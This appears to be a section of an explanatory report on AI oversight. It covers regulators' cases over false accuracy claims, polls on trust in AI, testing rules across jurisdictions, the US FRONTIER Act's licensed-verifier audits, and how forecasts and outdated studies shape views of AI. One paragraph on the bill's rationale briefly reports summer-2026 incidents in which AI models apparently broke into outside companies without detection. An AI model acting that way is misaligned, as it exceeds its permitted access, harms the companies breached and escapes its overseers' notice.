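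A flagged article would be hardly more suspicious than one picked at random. An editor who believed the advertisement would still accuse writers with some confidence, and about eight of every nine accusations would be false.

The commission's order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company also had to keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report on its compliance, but it did not have to pay a fine.

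The case against Presto Automation concerned what investors had been told. The listed company sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, and had said the system removed the need for human order takers. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that most orders had needed human help. Presto had also not disclosed that, until September 2022, the units in restaurants ran on another company's speech recognition. Presto agreed to an order against further violations. The regulator imposed no fine, partly because the company had cooperated and was in poor financial health.

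Investors would have had trouble discovering this. A customer who ordered a burger had no easy way to tell whether a person elsewhere had corrected the order. Workado's buyers could at least have tried the product on texts whose authors they knew, though few small customers would think to do so. Large organisations don't always test first either. Hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model relying on the company's own figures.

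These two cases show that some companies made false claims, but they don't show how common such claims are, because regulators choose whom to investigate. Both involved statements that someone could check. A regulator can show that a percentage is wrong, but would find it very hard to prove in court that OpenAI had not begun an "AGI era". If regulators punish only precise claims, companies may have a reason to make vaguer ones, although neither case shows that this has happened.

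### What the public thinks of AI companies

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively. In the results, published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies and 62% had little or none in the government. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and more than half of them gave the same answers.

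In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety. Fewer said the government or the companies themselves should. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

Polls like these measure attitudes to AI in general, which depend on more than how well it works. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that trust also depends on the institution using the technology. For instance, someone may trust a diagnostic program because they trust their hospital, without knowing the program's error rate.

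General distrust of AI companies also does little to protect people from a particular wrong answer, because people can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI. About half of the adults who do say they have seen information they thought was inaccurate, and about a third have trouble telling what is true.

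### What laws ask developers to test

Most official rules on testing AI let developers check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, bills, guidance and national strategies in 19 countries and the European Union. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models. It reports 136 provisions on evaluating AI, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow evaluation by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and are counted in both groups.

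Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those six apply to the company that built the model. One is in South Korea. The other is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, in which they try to make the model misbehave. The EU can fine developers that don't do this, but the article doesn't require them to use outside testers. A voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions.

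Counting provisions gives a line in a national strategy the same weight as an article of the AI Act, so the totals are a poor guide to how strictly any one country treats developers. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without defining what counts as failing it, so a company could get a terrible result and still comply. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

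Governments have some power as customers. Japan's procurement guidelines require suppliers of generative AI to pass a check before release and again after a major update. The requirement applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, but it covers new versions, which many outside evaluations miss.

California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and say whether outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use outside evaluators. New York has a similar transparency law. Illinois's SB 315 differs mainly by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

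### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives, a bill that would make outside checks a national requirement. It sorts companies by the computing power they use to train models and by their revenue and spending over the past three years. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

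| Developer | Who is covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety plan |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | A licensed verifier also assesses whether its safety measures are adequate |

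The verifiers, called independent verification organisations, would need a licence from the Department of Commerce. They could read a company's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the government within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Ignoring such an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

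This is contracted evaluation by the definitions in Section 1, because each company would choose and hire its own verifier. To compensate, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require applicants for a verifier's licence to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

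Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising yet. He likes that it leaves the technical standards to specialists, who can change them as AI changes. He also thinks verifiers will compete on quality, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But developers might also prefer a lenient verifier. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, provided that the department can recognise a lenient assessment. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

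The case for compulsory outside checks rests partly on the incidents of summer 2026. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public learned of them only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is less convincing for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face noticed itself, than for Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone detecting it at the time. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, so he has a stake in the idea.

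OpenAI also supports the plan, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Companies would gain something from the bill, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. An earlier draft would have blocked state laws on AI development more broadly, but only for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that this block on state laws made the draft harmful overall. King quotes him calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

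The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is less satisfied. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the limits on state laws would apply immediately and never expire, while a market of qualified verifiers would take years to develop. Meanwhile, the country could have neither new state rules nor a working federal system. Delaying the limits until enough verifiers had licences would fix this without changing the rest of the bill.

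ARI also objects that companies would still weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks and decide whether to release it. The bill uses that comparison as its standard, and a verifier would check the company's judgement. But the verifier could not stop a release, and the government could step in only when the danger was imminent. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), Jim Germer calls the bill a meaningful step but says oversight would begin too late unless companies also kept records as events happened, since an auditor who arrives after an incident can examine only what someone wrote down.

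King found two gaps of his own. A company that had spent well over $10 billion on AI but not yet earned anything could avoid the strictest tier. And the government could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even if companies learned to build equally capable models with less computing. This has already happened at Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The bill would not count any of these as frontier models.

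Even a perfect version of the bill would cover only catastrophic risks, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would not have required anyone to test Workado's detector or a chatbot's answers about polling places.

The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. On 29 September, the heads of the leading AI companies instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

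### Do people overrate AI because they rely on its developers?

The best available test suggests that the public underestimates AI, at least its speed of progress. One would expect the opposite if companies supply most of the claims and exaggerate them. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders came closest and were only slightly too optimistic.

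Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September. Believing the companies' own forecasts would have brought someone closer to the truth than dismissing them as marketing.

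Todd's scoring supports only limited conclusions. It covers one period of very fast progress, when company leaders who always predict fast progress will look wise. Revenue shows what people will pay for, which can include a product that later disappoints them. FrontierMath has answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of that kind. The scoring also can't show what the public would have believed if it had heard less from developers.

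People can underestimate what AI will do next year and still trust today's chatbots too much. The superforecasters misjudged the pace of change. A voter who believes a chatbot's wrong registration deadline has misjudged the reliability of one answer, and better forecasts of FrontierMath scores would not prevent that. The experiments on reliance found too much trust in some settings and too little in others, so it is too simple to say that society overrates AI. The evidence for overrating is strongest where people can't check the answers, as in Jones's experiment, or where a company has made a false claim about a specific product.

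Pew's survey supports this distinction. Only 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the AI experts. The public was largely unconvinced by the industry's promises, although people can expect harm from AI and still think it is very powerful.

### When an outside study is out of date

Independent studies can make people underrate AI, because the studies take time and readers keep citing them after the products have changed. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months (see Section 6). A business that used the first figure to plan for 2027 would have expected agents to fail 39 out of 40 freelance projects, when the newest model was failing about 23 out of 40.

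METR, an independent source, found in a randomised trial that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%. A manager who still quotes that finding is probably wrong, by METR's own later account.

Old test results can also make a product look better than it is, because an update that improves one ability may damage another. In Bellingcat's test, GPT-5 was worse at locating photographs than an older OpenAI model, so anyone who judged it by the older model's results would have trusted it too much.

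The Stanford news test shows how quickly even an efficient study can go out of date. The researchers collected the answers in February 2026 and published the results in June. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released newer leading models. The low scores on questions with a false detail may no longer hold, while the finding about Hindi may last longer if the newer chatbots still have trouble finding Hindi articles. Nobody can tell without running the test again. The voting test was more useful to people deciding whether to trust a chatbot that autumn, because it covered answers from October and came out in November.
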